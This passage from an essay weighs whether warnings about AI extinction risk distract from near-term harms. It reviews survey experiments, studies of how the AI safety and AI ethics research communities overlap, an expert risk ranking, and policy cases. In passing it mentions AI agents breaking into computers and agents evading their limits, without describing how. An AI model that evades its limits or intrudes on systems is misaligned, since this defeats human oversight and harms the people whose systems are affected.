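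The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. As expected, the headlines about existential threats led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction argument depends on how these headlines affected views of immediate harms.

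| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after existential headlines | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Borderline |
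| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though most are small enough to be chance. The one decrease, in perceived impact in the second experiment, only just missed the usual standard of evidence after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment, whose result makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But the two experiments differed, since half of the participants in the second were British and each participant rated only one statement of each kind, so a small effect in some groups remains possible.

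People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. That goes too far, because the experiment measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, and years of repeated warnings might have a different effect. It also didn't test the most plausible kind of competition, in which a newspaper runs an article about extinction in place of one about a biased hiring tool. And the answers date from 2024, before AI agents had broken into anyone's computers.

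There seems to be no direct replication yet, but a related study suggests that talking about extinction is a poor way to win the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the famous warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when suicides linked to chatbots were widely reported in the news.

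Trippenbach and colleagues want stronger rules against catastrophic risks and propose campaigning about everyday harms to get them. If they are right, attention to present harms helps with AGI risks, contrary to the claim that it takes attention away from them. But people who are angry about chatbots' effects on children may get a law on that subject and then lose interest. The study tested which messages appeal to people but did not test which laws result.

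### Two research communities that rarely meet

Researchers who work on near-term harms usually call their field AI ethics, and those who work on AGI risks usually call theirs AI safety. Roytburg and Miller measured how much the two fields work together. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. The two fields were almost the same size, and only 9.5% of the papers used keywords from both.

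Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. In their summary, Roytburg and Miller report that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. In their detailed results, the figure is 88.1% for the best-connected 5% of authors, so the shortest chain of co-authors from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher nearly always goes through one of them.

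Most of this apparent fragility has little to do with safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the two labels at random among the authors, the figure was still 86.4%. A few people write many papers with many colleagues, so they would connect almost any two groups you chose.

The division between safety and ethics researchers is real, but the headline numbers make it look cleaner than it is. A chain of at most five co-author links connects a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of cases. That is less than the 21.5% expected by chance, but more than the 15.0% for two ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are also rather scattered among themselves. By the study's own keywords, 51% of the authors with at least two papers had done some work on both sides.

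Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied the content of papers rather than their authorship. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety researchers and laboratories. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the concerns of both fields. They classified papers that scored below 3 on both measures as disengaged, and 95.4% of the papers fell into this group.

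The other 163 papers fell into three groups:

- 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without examining where they conflict.
- 59 engaged with the other field and tried to build something with it, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging.
- 32 mainly attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do this.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scores can't show that disengagement is a deliberate refusal, as they describe it. Someone who writes about making an image classifier more reliable may have no opinion about AI ethics and no reason to mention it. The scores are also fairly rough. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, they agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later agreement is a weaker check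 than an independent one.

Fields can be separate without competing. Dentists and heart surgeons rarely write papers together, but they don't take each other's patients. Even a perfect measure of the separation between ethics and safety research would therefore not show that they compete. Showing that would require evidence that ethics research lost money, jobs or students because safety research gained them. Neither study tested for this, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funding among the questions they leave open.

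The little evidence available on funding doesn't suggest that work on present harms suddenly lost money. In August 2023, months after the first wave of extinction warnings, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These grants don't settle the question, because the foundations might have given even more without the warnings, and one laboratory's safety budget may be larger than all of them combined. A better test would be to track many funders over several years and check whether those that began to pay for AI safety cut their spending on AI ethics.

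### How experts rank the risks

If resources are limited, someone has to decide which risks come first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 kinds of risk in *The AI Risk Repository*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

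For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and companies add no new safeguards. These risks match the three categories only approximately.

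| Risk | Nearest category | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | Misuse and AGI risks | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | None | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | None, or misuse | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | Near-term harms | 3.44 | 12.8% |

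The top five risks include at least one from each category and two that don't fit the categories well. Only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth, so their order means little. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to name their three greatest concerns, only 26.8% chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks. Relying too much on AI ranked eighth on that list and 20th by severity.

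The ranking can't be used to choose between the distraction argument and its reverse. The case for putting AGI risks first depends on extinction being far worse than any ordinary disaster, but this scale counts both a million deaths and eight billion deaths as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which risks people could reduce, or what it would cost. These questions matter because a moderate risk that is cheap to fix may deserve money before a severe one that nobody knows how to prevent.

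The probabilities are probably too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The order of the risks could also be affected, because some may be inflated more than others. Each expert rated only their own specialities, so a few anxious specialists could move one risk up the list.

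### Political time

Competition for attention is most plausible in politics, where time is scarcest, but there is hardly any direct evidence of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's results provide little evidence about how institutions choose their agendas, spend money or direct regulators' attention. It also cites research by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible. To show that attention to AGI risks displaced attention to those harms, researchers would need to know what governments would otherwise have done.

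Individual cases provide evidence on both sides. At the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four discussions about risks were on subjects related to catastrophe, and only one was on democracy, rights and fairness. But the summit might not have happened without fears of catastrophe, and it did not replace a planned summit on bias. Britain's AI Security Institute has since ruled out work on bias, though this changed its work very little.

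President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Donald Trump later revoked, is evidence against the claim that warnings about extinction distract from near-term harms. Officials wrote it when those warnings were at their height, and it covered bias, privacy, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous models. On the other side, Roytburg and Miller complain that major international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias, although the 2025 report they cite did cover it.

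A proper test would not be very difficult, because legislatures publish records of their hearings and bills. Researchers could count the hours spent on each category before and after the warnings of spring 2023, and compare countries where the warnings received more and less coverage. They should also count hearings on other technologies. If the time for AGI risks came from debates about social media or space travel, the distraction argument would be wrong that bias lost attention, but right that some topic did.

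### Cooperation without agreement

People can work together without settling any of this. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose that the two sides seek an "incompletely theorized agreement", meaning that they support the same policy for different reasons. For example, two campaigners might support a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, one because the reports would reveal discrimination and the other because they would reveal agents evading their limits. Stix and Maas summarize the idea in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021).

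Such an agreement is easiest while the policy is vague. People's reasons for supporting it matter again once someone has to decide which incidents companies must report, or which ones a small agency should investigate first. The agreement may still be worth having, because it is easier to argue about an agency's priorities once the agency exists.

Critical bridging is more demanding, because researchers in the two fields have to say openly where they disagree while they work on shared problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found several such problems. Researchers in both fields complain that tests of AI systems often don't measure what they are supposed to, so they could agree on what a test has to prove. They also propose safeguards that can interfere with each other. One ethics paper noted that methods for removing toxic language have made models more biased against marginalised groups, which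 an engineer who checks only for toxic language would miss.

Roytburg and Miller suggest ways to make cooperation between safety and ethics researchers more likely. A single test could require a model both to resist attempts to get round its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. People from both fields could review conference papers, and each field could borrow the other's methods. Safety researchers' tools for examining a model's internal workings could help explain why a hiring tool rejects women. Ethics researchers' experience of involving the public in decisions about technology could help settle whose values a system should follow.

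There is also a good case for keeping the fields apart. They need different skills, and independent groups may find things that a merged field would miss because everyone in it had learned to ask the same questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept this, and say that some disagreements are about values and that a false consensus should not obscure them. They also think confrontation can be useful because it can expose hidden assumptions. A company might prefer a single, friendly field of "responsible AI" that it could fund and quote. Critics who are independent of the safety researchers are freer to say that a warning is exaggerated or a test is worthless.
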